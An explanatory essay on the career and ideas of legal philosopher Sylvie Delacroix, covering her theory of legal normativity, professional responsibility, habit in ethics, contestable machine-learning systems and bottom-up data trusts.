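# Sylvie Delacroix: career and work, from legal philosophy to digital law

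## Education and early work on why law binds

Sylvie Delacroix is a legal theorist and philosopher who holds the Jeff Price Chair in Digital Law at King's College London and directs its Centre for Data Futures. She is also a visiting professor at Tohoku University in Japan. Her work ranges from legal philosophy and professional ethics to the governance of personal data and how AI systems express uncertainty. According to her King's staff profile, *Professor Sylvie Delacroix*, the common theme is agency, and she looks for whatever can weaken people's capacity to question how things are. She came to that subject from the older question of how rules that people make can bind other people.

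Delacroix studied in Belgium, at Saint-Louis University in Brussels and at the Université de Louvain-la-Neuve. She then went to Trinity College, Cambridge, on a Knox scholarship and completed a doctorate in the philosophy of law. While a lecturer at the University of Kent, she won a year at the Radcliffe Institute for Advanced Study, Harvard's residential centre for scholars and artists. Harvard Gazette's *The Radcliffe Institute names 2004-5 fellows* (2004) lists her among 46 fellows chosen from 765 applicants, with a project called "Religious Absolutism and Secular Normativity". She later taught at University College London (UCL). The contributor notes to *New Waves in Philosophy of Law* (2011), as reprinted by the bookseller Akademibokhandeln, list her as a lecturer there and director of the UCL Centre for Ethics and Law. King's College London's *Professor Sylvie Delacroix appointed as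 inaugural Jeff Price Chair in Digital Law* (2024) adds that she founded the centre and was a reader, the British rank just below professor, before she moved to Birmingham.

| Institution | Post | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| University of Kent | Lecturer in law | In post by June 2004 |
| Radcliffe Institute, Harvard | Evelyn Green Davis Fellow | 2004–05 |
| University College London | Lecturer, later reader | In post by 2011 |
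| University of Birmingham | Professor of Law and Ethics | In post by October 2018, until early 2024 |
| King's College London | Jeff Price Chair in Digital Law | From 1 March 2024 |

### What it means for law to bind

Suppose a statute makes it a crime to shelter migrants without papers, and a woman is on trial for giving a family her spare room. The judge thinks the statute is unjust, so she has a moral reason to acquit, but she also has a prudential reason to convict, because she wants to keep her job. Does the statute add a further reason simply because it is the law? Anyone who says yes thinks the statute has normativity, meaning that it gives people reasons to act, or binds them, and doesn't merely describe what they do.

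Legal positivism makes this harder to explain. Positivists hold that whether a rule is law depends on social facts, such as a vote in a legislature, and not on the rule's moral merit. The statute is therefore valid law however bad it is. Positivists must then explain why a fact about how some legislators voted should give the judge a reason to do anything. Older theories of natural law traced law's force to God or to nature, but positivists gave up that answer. Jotwell's *On (Not) Explaining Law's Reason-Giving Power*, a review of an essay by the philosopher David Enoch, points to some irony in leading positivists treating law's normativity as an urgent project, since they deny any necessary tie between law and morality.

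According to *The Problem of Normativity in Contemporary Legal Theory* (Del Mar, 2009), theorists usually ask how legal norms work as reasons for action. Delacroix thinks this question is too narrow. In *Understanding normativity* (2019), a paper that restates and defends her early work, she rejects two common definitions. If normativity is just law's capacity to guide conduct, its strength varies with circumstances and with how clearly people understand the rules. Equating it with obligation is worse, in her view. When a judge acquits despite a statute, the statute has failed to oblige her in that case, but law still has force in her courtroom. Delacroix argues that such moments best reveal the everyday social practices that give law its force.

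### Hart, Kelsen and Schmitt

Delacroix developed her position against the two most influential legal positivists of the twentieth century, the Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart and the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen. Hart said that he and Kelsen both aimed to explain law's normative dimension. In the abstract of *Hart's and Kelsen's Concepts of Normativity Contrasted* (2004), Delacroix argued that they differ most in what they wanted an explanation to achieve.

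Hart wanted to show how law's normativity appears in what people say and do. They treat rules as standards, criticise those who break them and accept such criticism as fair. Delacroix calls this a "downstream" account because it takes for granted that law is normative and describes the results. Kelsen worked upstream, asking what makes it possible for law to bind at all. He ruled out appeals to morality, because they led back to natural law, and appeals to social facts, because he held that no statement about what *is* the case can yield a conclusion about what *ought* to be.

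A statute is valid because a constitution authorises it. Kelsen's solution was that lawyers must presuppose a further norm, the Basic Norm, which makes the constitution itself valid. He started from the premise that lawyers have knowledge of legal norms. He argued that they can have it only if they connect an offence with its penalty by a special "ought" relation, which he called imputation, much as scientists connect events by causation. He concluded that lawyers must be presupposing this relation. Someone who sees only power where lawyers see law will reject the premise, and Kelsen conceded that he had no argument to compel such a person to accept it.

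Legal philosophers have long disagreed about what this presupposition amounts to. Joseph Raz and, later, Brian Bix read Kelsen as saying that people may choose whether to view law as normative. Delacroix objects that Kelsen explicitly rejected any theory on which law binds only those who recognise it, since that would make each person's will the source of law's force. Raz relied on Kelsen's early remark that an anarchist refuses to presuppose the Basic Norm, but Kelsen later withdrew it and said that an anarchist could describe the law as a system of valid norms without approving of it. Kelsen's texts support Delacroix's reading better than her opponents'. She grants, however, that theirs may be the only one that works for a philosopher who keeps Kelsen's strict gap between "is" and "ought".

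Delacroix shows that Kelsen's own version runs into trouble over which Basic Norm lawyers should presuppose. After a successful revolution, they presuppose one that supports the new constitution because people now by and large obey the new order. That obedience is a social fact of exactly the kind Kelsen had banned. Delacroix points out that a key passage in the second edition of his *Pure Theory of Law* no longer mentions the Basic Norm's "content", and that he finally called the norm a fiction. He had seen the danger as early as 1920, when he compared a purely legal choice of legal starting point to Baron Munchausen pulling himself out of a swamp by his own pigtail.

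Delacroix faults both Hart and Kelsen for dismissing as out of place the question of how law comes to be normative. Her 2005 article *Schmitt's Critique of Kelsenian Normativism* develops this point through the work of Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party. Schmitt complained that Kelsen treated the legal order as a closed system of norms and ignored how any such order becomes real. Delacroix accepts the complaint but rejects Schmitt's own answer, a founding decision that emerges from "normative nothingness" and belongs to a sovereign people with almost divine powers. She calls this a dangerous political fable. In the abstract on PhilPeople, she writes that Schmitt ultimately failed to take up the challenge he had himself raised. She attempted to take it up in her first book, without relying on Schmitt.

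### The argument of *Legal Norms and Normativity*

The book came out in 2006. Its first half, "Recoiling Strategies", discusses Montaigne, Kelsen and Hart, who, according to Delacroix, each approached the question of law's origins and then drew back. The sixteenth-century essayist Michel de Montaigne is the frankest. He saw that laws have small and accidental beginnings, feared that people who learned this would come to despise the law, and recommended that they obey it simply because it is the law. Delacroix finds a strong parallel with Kelsen, whose Basic Norm also stops the questioning.

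Delacroix's alternative, in *Legal Norms and Normativity* (2006), is a genealogical explanation. She describes how social interaction makes law binding, and rests law's force on nothing beyond that interaction. The word "genealogical" recalls Nietzsche, who traced morality to its origins in order to discredit it. According to the law bookseller Wildy's description of the book, Delacroix differs from Nietzsche in drawing on recent ethical theory to make sense of socially contingent moral values, without concluding that they are worthless.

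In outline, Delacroix argues that people produce law's normativity daily, rather than once and for all at a founding moment. They do so whenever a judge, legislator or citizen weighs what the law demands against morality or prudence. On this account, a revolution is a dramatic case of the same activity. Whether people can bind themselves through law depends on whether they can articulate a better way of living together and commit themselves to it. How they understand that effort depends on what they think moral judgements are.

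Delacroix holds that the truth of moral judgements traces back to our own social practices, not to moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks or does. A genealogical explanation can hardly appeal to such independent facts, since they would bring back the kind of external guarantee that natural law relied on. If there were such facts about justice, the judge who refuses to convict would be reporting something she had found, and could be wrong in the way an observer can. On Delacroix's view, the judge's refusal helps to shape the standards by which her community will judge the next case. The judge cannot pass responsibility for those standards to God, nature or reason. The same is true of the legislators who wrote the statute and the citizen who broke it.

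Delacroix says that this "dramatically increases" our responsibility, but a judge who believes in independent moral facts still has to find out what they are and answer for how she treats the defendant. Delacroix's account adds responsibility for the standards themselves, which bears more heavily on a supreme court than on a citizen with a spare room.

Danny Priel (2007), in his review of *Legal Norms and Normativity*, made two objections to its core argument. One is that Delacroix is inconsistent about Kelsen. She writes that Montaigne, Kelsen and Hart all failed because they took law's normative dimension as given and never asked what makes it possible, yet elsewhere in the book she says that Kelsen, unlike Hart, does ask this. Priel calls the general charge odd, because the Basic Norm is Kelsen's proposed answer. He is right about the wording, but a weaker form of the charge still holds,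 because Kelsen asked what lawyers must presuppose but refused to ask what people do, over time, that makes the presupposition reasonable. The 2019 paper distinguishes the two theorists more carefully, describing Hart as taking normativity as given and Kelsen as asking the right question after ruling out the means of answering it.

Priel's other objection is that Delacroix attacks a position nobody holds. He doubts that "there is a single moral realist in the world" as she defines "moral realism". That may be fair to the definition he cites, but it is less convincing for the broader view that moral judgements are true because of facts independent of our practices, which has serious defenders, including Enoch. To answer them, Delacroix needs to show that their view is false, not just that it would lighten our responsibility. Priel also mentions a historical case from the book, the French Parliament's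 decision in 1593 to challenge the law that only a Catholic could be king. The case is useful because it shows an institution confronting an inherited rule about who may govern.

### Hart's fear, and whether law ought to bind

Late in life, Hart worried that moral standards might not be strong enough to bind us if they come from us. In a 1986 review of a book by the philosopher Bernard Williams, he wrote that if ethics had no foundation outside human beings, the sense that "I must" do something would come from deep inside us, and "the fear is that this will not be enough".

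Delacroix took up the remark in *Meta-Ethical Agnosticism in Legal Theory* (2010). In the abstract on PhilPeople, she attributes the fear to a dualist outlook that Hart shared with much of contemporary legal theory. She calls him a bald naturalist, meaning that he took the natural world to contain only the inert facts that the natural sciences describe. On that view, a moral demand must either come from outside nature or be a mere feeling. Delacroix favours a non-reductive naturalism, which counts human customs and habits as part of nature too. A child with needs and desires picks up habits, which become shared practices and then standards that the adult applies to herself. On this account, a theory has no gap between "is" and "ought" to bridge and need only explain how people come to have standards.

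This account is an attractive reply to Hart, but it does not settle what the judge should do. It explains why the statute has some pull on her and why she would feel she had to justify an acquittal. It would also explain why racial laws have the same pull on a loyal official who administers them. A genealogy of how law comes to bind people can be given for wicked legal systems as well as decent ones, so it does not show whether the law ought to bind them.

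Delacroix can respond, because she ties law's force to people's capacity to articulate a better way of living together, but this leaves open whose standards decide what is better. If the community's own standards decide, the racial laws may pass. If a standard beyond the community decides, her account seems to depend on independent moral facts after all. She could answer that practices contain the means of their own criticism, as when a court uses a principle of equality against the statute before it. Often they do, but the genealogy does not guarantee it. The American legal philosopher Brian Leiter, himself a naturalist, concludes that disputes about what we ought to do come down to a clash of wills or feelings. Delacroix replies that naturalists need not accept this. Her reply allows for moral judgements that are more than preferences, but it does not show the judge which of them are correct.

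Other writers have proposed the kind of standard that is missing here, one the judge could check her statute against. In *Legality and Commitment* (2025), Felipe Jiménez accepts for the sake of argument that there is no general duty to obey the law. He argues that law can still make a real difference to what a person should do if she has committed herself to it, and that a legal system's respect for the rule of law is one important reason to make that commitment. This is close to what Delacroix says about commitment, but it adds a test that some legal systems will fail. David Dyzenhaus, whose book *The Long Arc of Legality* (2022) is mentioned in a later Jotwell review, finds standards internal to law in the reciprocity between rulers and subjects.

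Delacroix might not regard the gap as a failure. She had separated normativity from obligation from the start, and a theory that specified when judges should obey would relieve them of the responsibility the book assigns to them. Her theory had a more pressing need for a psychological account of habit. Her reply to Hart relies on habit to connect what people judge right with what reliably moves them to act, but the 2006 book's language of articulating and committing makes binding ourselves sound deliberate. She did not publish a full account of habit until "Law and Habits" (2017) and the book that followed it.

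## Professional ethics and habit, from University College London to the 2022 book

Delacroix's work on habit began at UCL, where she turned from the authority of law to the conduct of professionals. Besides the Centre for Ethics and Law, she founded the Centre for Virtual Environments and the Professions there, according to King's College London. She also won a Leverhulme Prize from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder. Her biography on Thomson Reuters' legal blog dates the prize to 2010, and the grant number, PLP2010/0096, supports that date. In the acknowledgements of *Habitual Ethics?* (2022), she credits the prize with giving her time for research and traces the book's questions to a period of leave in 2011.

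### Doctors under pressure in virtual reality

Some of this work was experimental. What professionals say they would do in a hard case may differ from what they do when facing an angry person. Immersive virtual reality lets researchers stage such an encounter without a real patient.

Pan, Slater and colleagues (2016), in *The Responses of Medical General Practitioners to Unreasonable Patient Demand for Antibiotics*, recruited 12 experienced general practitioners (GPs, the British term for family doctors) and nine trainees. Delacroix was the last-named author. Each doctor sat at a real desk and wore a headset that showed a consulting room, with a virtual medical student alongside. An elderly woman with a sore throat and a mild cough came in with her daughter, and the student read out the woman's temperature, pulse and blood pressure, which were normal. The likely cause was a virus, which antibiotics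 cannot treat, but the daughter demanded them anyway. An experimenter triggered her lines from a control panel. If the doctor refused, she grew angrier, complained about her ruined holiday and threatened to go to the local health authority.

This is a real dilemma for GPs. Needless prescriptions breed resistant bacteria, which harm other patients later, but refusing upsets the people in the room and carries a small risk for a patient of that age. Eight of the nine trainees and seven of the 12 experienced doctors prescribed the antibiotics.

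Pan and colleagues took this as reasonable evidence that experience helps doctors withstand pressure, though they called the results preliminary. The evidence is thin, because if the two groups were equally likely to prescribe, chance would produce a gap this wide in the same direction about one time in seven. Some doctors also offered a delayed prescription, a compromise that the yes-or-no measure didn't capture. The overall figure is more striking, since 15 of 21 doctors gave in to pressure from animated characters. But the researchers didn't ask the doctors beforehand what they thought was right, so nobody can say how many acted against their own principles.

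Several participants thought the simulation would be useful in training. Delacroix later co-wrote *A Discussion of Virtual Reality As a New Tool for Training Healthcare Professionals* (2018), which recommends the technology for teaching clinicians to communicate. She also wrote a chapter with Catrina Denvir, a member of the 2016 team, on using virtual reality to show students the gap between their ethical stands and their behaviour.

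### What courts miss about professionals

In *Professional Responsibility* (2021), which the *Oxford Journal of Legal Studies* printed in its 2022 volume, Delacroix argues that people who are ill, facing prosecution or newly out of work are vulnerable in ways that go beyond knowing less than an expert. Someone can become "the person who has cancer" overnight, in her own eyes as well as other people's. Lawyers usually explain the special duties of professionals by unequal knowledge, such as a doctor knowing things that the patient doesn't, but Delacroix thinks such inequality exists with every expert. A climber's life may depend on what her mountain guide knows, but licensing and warnings about risk can deal with that dependence.

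This is sense-of-self vulnerability, in which a person's ability to form and maintain her own identity is at risk. Delacroix describes identity as a back-and-forth between what happens to a person and what she makes of it. A doctor who treats a patient as a case can make the second part much harder for her, even if he informs her fully. The idea changes who has distinctly professional responsibilities. Psychiatrists, teachers and criminal lawyers clearly do, but a commercial lawyer who advises on a takeover does not, and owes the client roughly what a scuba instructor owes a diver.

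Delacroix's main example of judges going wrong is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2015. An obstetrician had not told Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, that her baby's shoulders might get stuck during birth. The lower courts had deferred to what other doctors considered reasonable practice. The Supreme Court instead required doctors to disclose any risk that a reasonable patient, or the particular patient being treated, would find significant.

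Many commentators welcomed the ruling. Delacroix points out that the judges had noticed many patients feel intimidated by their doctors, yet responded only by requiring more information. She fears that doctors will protect themselves by listing every conceivable risk, which could leave a frightened patient feeling even more powerless. She supports this prediction about doctors' behaviour mainly with other writers' predictions.

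Delacroix prefers an earlier case, *Tracey* (2014), about a decision not to attempt resuscitation. The Court of Appeal held that the right to private and family life entitled the patient to a discussion of her wishes and feelings. Delacroix would extend this "duty to consult" to every professional relationship in which a person's sense of self is at stake, in law and education as well as medicine.

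*Marr v Lambeth* (2006) shows what Delacroix's proposal would change. A former pupil with reading difficulties sued over his education. His teacher had kept him out of a weekly remedial class because attending would mark him out as different. This was a judgement about the boy's identity, and perhaps a kind one. The court asked whether any competent teacher could have acted this way, but not whether anyone had consulted his family. Under Delacroix's proposal, whether the family had been consulted would have been a central question. Judges could also answer it without deciding what good teaching is, a difficulty that has made them reluctant to hear such claims.

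One objection to the duty is that the law can't compel anyone to pay genuine attention. Delacroix accepts that some professionals will comply only outwardly, and compares the duty to rules against workplace discrimination, which achieve something limited but important.

It is harder to say when the duty applies. *Barker v Baxendale-Walker* concerned a tax lawyer who failed to warn his client that the authorities might reject a scheme meant to save the client millions. Delacroix says this client had no sense-of-self vulnerability. But she counts sudden poverty among its causes, and an unexpected tax bill of that size might ruin some people. A lawyer can find out whether a client is at such risk only by asking. The cautious course would be to consult every client, which might not be a bad thing, but the duty would then no longer distinguish criminal lawyers from commercial ones.

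### The reply to Richard and Daniel Susskind

In *The Future of the Professions* (2015), Richard and Daniel Susskind conclude that if clients need only knowledge, a machine that supplies it more cheaply should be welcome. They argue that most people can't afford first-rate professionals, that the service people do get is rarely world-class and that clients often can't judge it. In their view, people need their problems solved reliably, and an adviser's noble motives are a means to that end. Even if automation erodes the moral character of professional work, they say, the loss is worth accepting because so many people now go without help. This argument is serious because a tenant who can't pay a solicitor to fight her eviction doesn't get a solicitor's moral attention either.

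Delacroix first answered them in a 2017 talk, which The Law Society's *Ask an AI* summarises. In Thomson Reuters' *How could AI impact the justice system* (2018), she said it struck her how easily people judge automation by its results alone. She gave her full reply in *Computer Systems Fit for the Legal Profession?* (2018).

Delacroix accepts most of the charges against the professions and adds that they often fail to live up to their own ethical ideals. She objects that the Susskinds treat professions only as a remedy for limited knowledge. When the Susskinds weigh moral character against access, they never say what that character consists of, so it is easy to give up for the sake of access.

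Delacroix fills the gap with moral equality, the principle that people have equal worth whatever their traits or status. She draws on the philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni, who holds that exploiting someone's vulnerability to stop them from shaping their own identity is an attack on that equality. Lawyers meet clients at moments when it is easy to treat them this way. The Susskinds' trade-off is therefore between equal respect and equal access to expertise. Delacroix thinks society can have both if engineers design systems to support lawyers rather than replace them, and she puts the burden of proof on those who want to replace lawyers.

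Delacroix has no objection to automating parking fines. A harder case is an app that helps people who have just lost their jobs to claim severance pay. She thinks the app is valuable because the rules are complicated and many people would otherwise never claim. But she thinks it should also refer users to employment lawyers and, where necessary, to social or psychological support, since losing a job can upset a person's whole idea of herself.

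Support systems carry risks too. Delacroix cites an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people performed a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments. When the computer missed an event, the people without it did better. Delacroix expects lawyers to be at least as tempted to defer to a machine, because legal problems require value judgements and using a machine would spare them from making those judgements. Forecasting poses a different danger. One program predicted the outcomes of European Court of Human Rights cases with 79% accuracy. If lawyers drop every case with a poor forecast, courts will hear fewer of the losing arguments that sometimes, after enough repetition, change the law.

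In Legal Futures' *Susskind: Lawyers wrong to think technology cannot replace them*, Richard Susskind rejects the idea that empathy will protect lawyers from being replaced, because he sees no reason why machines should not outperform people at recognising and responding to clients' emotions. The legal scholar John Flood objects in Legal Futures' *Susskind: Machines will replace lawyers if they deliver better outcomes* that trusted advisers in a way don't deliver outcomes at all. They offer interpretations, connections and unexpected ideas, drawn from a wider view of the world than their clients have. But a machine might acquire that kind of expertise too.

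Delacroix makes a more basic objection, that algorithms can't address a jobless person's vulnerability however much empathy they display, but she doesn't explain why. The best reason is probably that other people attach a label such as "murderer", so the accused needs other people to see past it. If so, better emotion recognition doesn't help. Delacroix has a good answer to the Susskinds about what professions are for, but not about who will pay for them. Her argument doesn't help someone who has no lawyer, and a referral is only useful if the person they are referred to has time and funding.

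### What habits do for moral perception

Delacroix likes to quote G. K. Chesterton's remark that court officials see only "the usual man in the usual place", out of habit rather than wickedness or stupidity. In *Habitual Ethics?*, she argues against the natural conclusion, which many philosophers have drawn, that ethics requires people to escape their habits.

Delacroix begins by explaining that a habit arises when someone repeats an action or a way of thinking until it escapes their awareness, at least momentarily. She gives the example of a person who makes herself go jogging at seven every morning. After weeks of effort, the jogger still has no habit, because she has to talk herself into it each day. She has formed the habit when, one morning, she finds herself on the pavement in running clothes when she should be preparing for a video call.

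Delacroix denies that insensitivity to goals is what makes something a habit, although experimental researchers often define habits this way. An animal that keeps pressing a lever after the reward has lost its value shows this insensitivity, and the jogger who forgot her call seems to as well, but people also tie their shoelaces habitually and for a purpose. A habit also does not have to stay outside awareness once it has formed. A writer can notice and correct her verbal habits as she drafts, and someone who habitually shakes hands can train herself during a pandemic to apologise for not doing so.

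Habits therefore range from tics to skills. The better ones allow what Delacroix calls pre-reflective agency, which is acting intelligently without deliberating first. She takes from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch the idea that what we attend to largely determines our moral choices before we make them. A GP who never notices a withdrawn child in her surgery will not deliberate about whether to report neglect. Xueni Pan and others used virtual reality to test how expertise and mental load affected GPs' ability to notice signs that a child was at risk.

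The same mechanism can blunt perception. Habits stay useful while they are plastic, meaning that people can still adapt them to new circumstances and aims. A doctor whose habits have become rigid may miss how a patient differs from the usual one. Delacroix says that Aristotle, who made habit central to good character, said little about how good habits change. She gives a large role to humility, the readiness to doubt that one has understood a situation, and to encounters with people who see the situation differently.

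The second half of the book turns to systems that shape many people's habits at once, such as law and, more recently, data-driven technology. Law lets citizens leave questions about how to live together to officials, so citizens may lose practice in asking them. A recommendation system infers a person's tastes from her past behaviour and offers more of the same, so she meets fewer things that might unsettle her habits, and her next choices confirm what the system inferred. Delacroix asks what would happen if people could no longer change habits formed this way, a prospect she calls a "mass disability". This is a conjecture, and confirming it would take evidence that heavy users of such systems become less able to change over the years, not just that they see a narrower range of material.

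### The symposium on *Habitual Ethics?*

The journal *Jurisprudence* held a symposium on the book, with reviews by Gerald Postema, Mario De Caro and Sarah Fine, according to King's College London. Postema largely builds on Delacroix's account, but he doubts that ordinary people can grasp another person's "whole way of being", as she asks, and proposes that they try to appreciate that person's particular experience instead. He also points to hospital emergency departments, where staff follow rehearsed protocols because improvising under stress leads to fatal mistakes. This example usefully complicates the book's praise of plasticity, though the two are compatible, since staff can follow a protocol strictly while treating a patient and revise it afterwards.

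De Caro criticizes her more strongly in *Comment on Sylvie Delacroix Habitual Ethics?*. He agrees that most of moral life is habitual, but thinks that reason may still decide the cases that matter most. He imagines Jim, who grew up among racists and later rejected their views. Jim finds a wounded woman from another ethnic group and feels an urge to run away, but he reasons his way past the habit and helps her. People judge habits good or bad by their values, and De Caro also asks what makes those values correct.

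Delacroix gives a contrary example, quoting professionals who took part in Nazi killings and felt sick at what they saw. Their revulsion came from older habits and was morally right, but they reasoned that they should overcome it. De Caro accepts the example. It is less clear-cut than either of them suggests, because one of the men wrote that the best cure for his weakness was to look at the dead more often: "Then it becomes a habit." Although his aim came from ideology, he relied on a new habit to overcome his revulsion.

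Her reply to the symposium appeared in 2024. In its opening lines, on PhilPeople, she returns to how much people do intelligently without deliberating, which De Caro had already granted. The book contains a better answer, that people step back from their habits by using other habits, including habits of evaluation. Jim could reason as he did presumably because he had learned to take certain objections seriously, perhaps from people his family despised.

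This weakens the idea that reason judges from outside, and it explains how Jim could change, but not why his new habits of evaluation are better than his old ones. Delacroix's early theory of law traced the standards that bind people back to their own practices, and it left the same question open.

### Ensemble contestability

Ensemble contestability is Delacroix's proposal that machine-learning systems should encourage people to challenge their outputs collectively and over time. She presents it in *Ensemble Contestability*, a set of slides, as a remedy for the hardening of habits that digital systems can cause. A right of appeal already lets an individual contest a decision about herself, but Delacroix wants designers to give people reasons to keep contesting outputs together.

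Suppose a group of medical practices uses a program to flag children who may be at risk of neglect. The program has learned from old case files to treat missed appointments as a warning sign. One doctor overrides a flag because the local bus company has cut the family's route. An ordinary appeal would correct that child's record and leave the program unchanged.

A system built for ensemble contestability might ask doctors for their own assessment before displaying its flag, which would keep them in the habit of looking at the child. It might then share their disagreements with colleagues and local families. After thirty similar challenges, the practices could see that the program was mistaking poor transport for neglect, and retrain it. They would keep inviting challenges because the retrained program would also go out of date.

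The idea develops a suggestion in Delacroix's reply to the Susskinds. There she favoured interactive machine learning, in which users regularly correct a system as it learns, because it would keep professionals from leaving their moral judgement to the machine. The collective element matters because a single doctor can't tell whether she has found an odd case or a flaw in the program.

Busy doctors may still click through the request for an assessment, making contestation another empty routine. If most doctors share a prejudice against certain families, their combined challenges could also make the program worse, which is a practical version of De Caro's question about values. Contestation also starts late, after a system has learned from people's data. Delacroix's other remedy, the data trust, gives people a collective say at that earlier stage.

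## Data trusts and public policy at Birmingham and the Alan Turing Institute

Delacroix developed the data trust while she was Professor in Law and Ethics at the University of Birmingham. During those years she also became a fellow of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Her first term ran from 24 January 2019 to 23 January 2021, according to the University of Birmingham's project record, *Turing Fellowship*. The university also lists her among the institute's 2024 fellows. According to STAI CDT's *Dr Elizabeth Black and Dr Yali Du are appointed Turing Fellows* (2024), that year's two-year fellowships began on 1 March, the day she took up her chair at King's. If she served the full term, her fellowship ended around the end of February 2026. She has also been a Mozilla fellow, according to platform.coop's *Sylvie Delacroix*.

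The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, made Delacroix one of three commissioners for its inquiry into algorithms in the justice system. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI, dates the commission's report to 4 June 2019. The commissioners found that criminal justice bodies were using algorithms without clear common standards or enough openness, and recommended a national register of these systems. A register would show the public which systems were in use but would not give people any say over the data that goes into them. Delacroix was working on how to give people that say with Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge.

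### Why individual rights are not enough

In *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), Delacroix and Lawrence begin with how small disclosures accumulate. One day's shopping reveals little about a person, but years of purchases, searches and messages form a detailed picture, which companies use to decide what she sees and what they offer her. Each decision is usually too minor to be worth contesting, but together they can change the course of her life, an effect Delacroix and Lawrence call "death by a thousand cuts".

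Delacroix had described sense-of-self vulnerability in patients and defendants, and here she and Lawrence extend the idea to anyone who leaves a data trail. A person's recorded past can limit who she becomes. Unlike her doctor, a company that buys and sells her data may never have any contact with her, which makes its responsibility easier to ignore.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes data subjects, the people the data is about, from data controllers, the organisations that decide how and why to process it. Data subjects can ask to see their data, move it elsewhere or have it erased, but few do. Delacroix and Lawrence cite a study in which some large organisations said they had never received a request for access, although the right had existed for more than 15 years. Many of the organisations the researchers contacted did not comply with the law.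 A person who wanted to use her rights fully would have to write to every company that held her data, including those she had never heard of, and chase the ones that answered badly.

### How a data trust would work

In a legal trust, one person holds something for the benefit of another. Delacroix and Lawrence trace trusts to fourteenth-century England and to crusaders who transferred their land to someone else before leaving. The common law gave them no remedy if they could not get it back, so a separate court of equity provided one.

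In a 2016 *Guardian* article, Lawrence suggested using trusts for personal data. He and Delacroix know of no earlier public proposal for "bottom-up" data trusts. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards had connected trusts with personal data in 2004, but in her proposal the trustees would have been the companies that collect the data. Under the 2019 proposal, the people the data is about set up the trust, and the trustee is independent of those companies.

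People pool their rights over their data in a trust whose terms suit them. One trust might favour medical research, another might seek payment for its members, and a third might share as little as possible. The trustee exercises the pooled rights according to those terms. She owes the members a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of undivided loyalty that is stricter than a duty to take reasonable care. She may draw a salary but may not let her own interests conflict with theirs. If members take her to court, she has to show that she acted loyally and prudently, and the court can intervene on their behalf.

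The trustee bargains with organisations that want the data. Someone joining a social network would name her trust instead of clicking "agree" on terms she hasn't read, and the network would have to deal with a trustee who had read them and represented many other users. Members who disliked their trust's approach could switch to another.

The trustee's bargaining power depends on the rights to data portability and erasure. She can use erasure to threaten to withdraw members' data from a company that misuses it, and portability to reward a company that respects the trust's terms by moving data to it. Yet the GDPR limits both rights. Portability covers only data that a person has "provided", and only where the company relies on that person's consent or a contract. A company can sometimes refuse erasure by pointing to an overriding legitimate interest in keeping the data, as credit reference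 agencies do. Borrowers have little say over these agencies and could use a strong negotiator, but a trustee acting for them would have little leverage because she could demand information about how the agencies work but could rarely take the data away.

A trust's bargaining power also grows with its membership, which could undermine the choice that the scheme depends on. Delacroix and Lawrence want many competing trusts, but they expect the most popular ones to have more influence over companies. People might then join the largest trust for its influence, even if a smaller one suited them better.

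### A patient's records

Suppose a researcher asks a woman for permission to use her medical records while she is waiting for biopsy results. She has to decide at a very stressful time, and her consent will probably cover only that study. Other researchers then can't easily combine her records with data from elsewhere, even if she would be glad to let them.

With data trusts, she could have made the choice years earlier, when she was well, by joining one that allowed research under certain conditions. The trustee might have given only health professionals access to the data and negotiated further safeguards for all members at once. Researchers would also gain, because they could use a large body of data that people had already agreed to share.

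If a patient later asks researchers to erase her data, the GDPR allows them to refuse when erasure would seriously impair their work, since a study's conclusions may depend on keeping everyone's data. Delacroix and Lawrence accept this exception but doubt that even the best-informed patients could follow the rules around it. A trustee could follow them, and would know to settle the terms before handing over any data, while it was still possible to withhold it.

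Delacroix and Lawrence don't think members' wishes should always prevail. They would consider a rule that obliged every trust to share certain kinds of health data, because they believe society can sometimes require people to contribute to a greater good. Under such a rule, patients could still choose among trusts, but every trust would share some health data.

### Ownership and information fiduciaries

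Delacroix and Lawrence think that owning their personal data would give people less control over it than they expect. Many people claim such ownership when they object to companies profiting from their data. Delacroix and Lawrence borrow a comparison from the legal scholar Barbara Evans, who likens data to a river running past someone's land rather than to a house. The landowner can use the water, but people downstream and the public also have claims on it. Similarly, a woman who publishes her genome also reveals facts about her brother, who may have wanted to keep them private.

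They add that money is a poor remedy for damage to someone's sense of self, and that owners would still have to monitor hundreds of companies on their own. Owners could pool their property and hire an agent, but that would effectively be a data trust. People can already pool the rights they have without first persuading a legislature to create new property.

The American constitutional lawyer Jack Balkin has proposed that companies holding personal data become "information fiduciaries", with duties to their users like those of doctors and lawyers. Governments would offer tax breaks and other incentives to companies that agreed. Balkin would keep the duties "not too broad", because broader duties might leave the companies unable to make any money from the data.

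Delacroix and Lawrence argue that this qualification exposes the flaw, because a company can't be wholly loyal to its users while it maximises the value of their data for its shareholders. They compare such a company to a doctor who earns a commission on the drugs she prescribes. She can reasonably charge for her time, but a commission gives her a financial stake in which treatment she chooses. They also point out that the duties Balkin proposes protect only people who have a contract with the company, which leaves out anyone whose data a broker bought from someone else. Balkin later suggested making companies pay for the wider harm their algorithms cause. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that he doesn't explain how to put a price on treating people as undesirable.

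Companies that depend on targeted advertising do have this conflict of interest, but it is much less clear that a company has one if it charges a subscription and makes no other use of the data. Another advantage of Balkin's approach, which Delacroix and Lawrence don't mention, is that a company's duties would protect all its users, including those who would never join a trust. Governments could impose modest duties on companies and still allow trustees to bargain for more.

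### Whether trustees can hold data rights

The sharpest legal objection came from a report for the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit that promotes better use of data. Queen Mary University of London and two law firms wrote it, according to the ODI's *Data trusts*. They concluded that data is not property in the sense that trust law requires, so nobody can hold it in a legal trust.

Delacroix and Lawrence answer that trustees hold rights rather than things. A trustee who looks after a bank account, for example, holds a right to payment from the bank rather than a pile of cash. A data trustee would likewise hold the right to demand a copy of the data or its erasure, whoever "owns" the data. This is a good answer to the report, but some rights are too closely tied to one person for anyone else to hold. A Canadian court took that view of a licence to practise dentistry. Delacroix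 and Lawrence see no obvious reason of public policy to treat data rights the same way.

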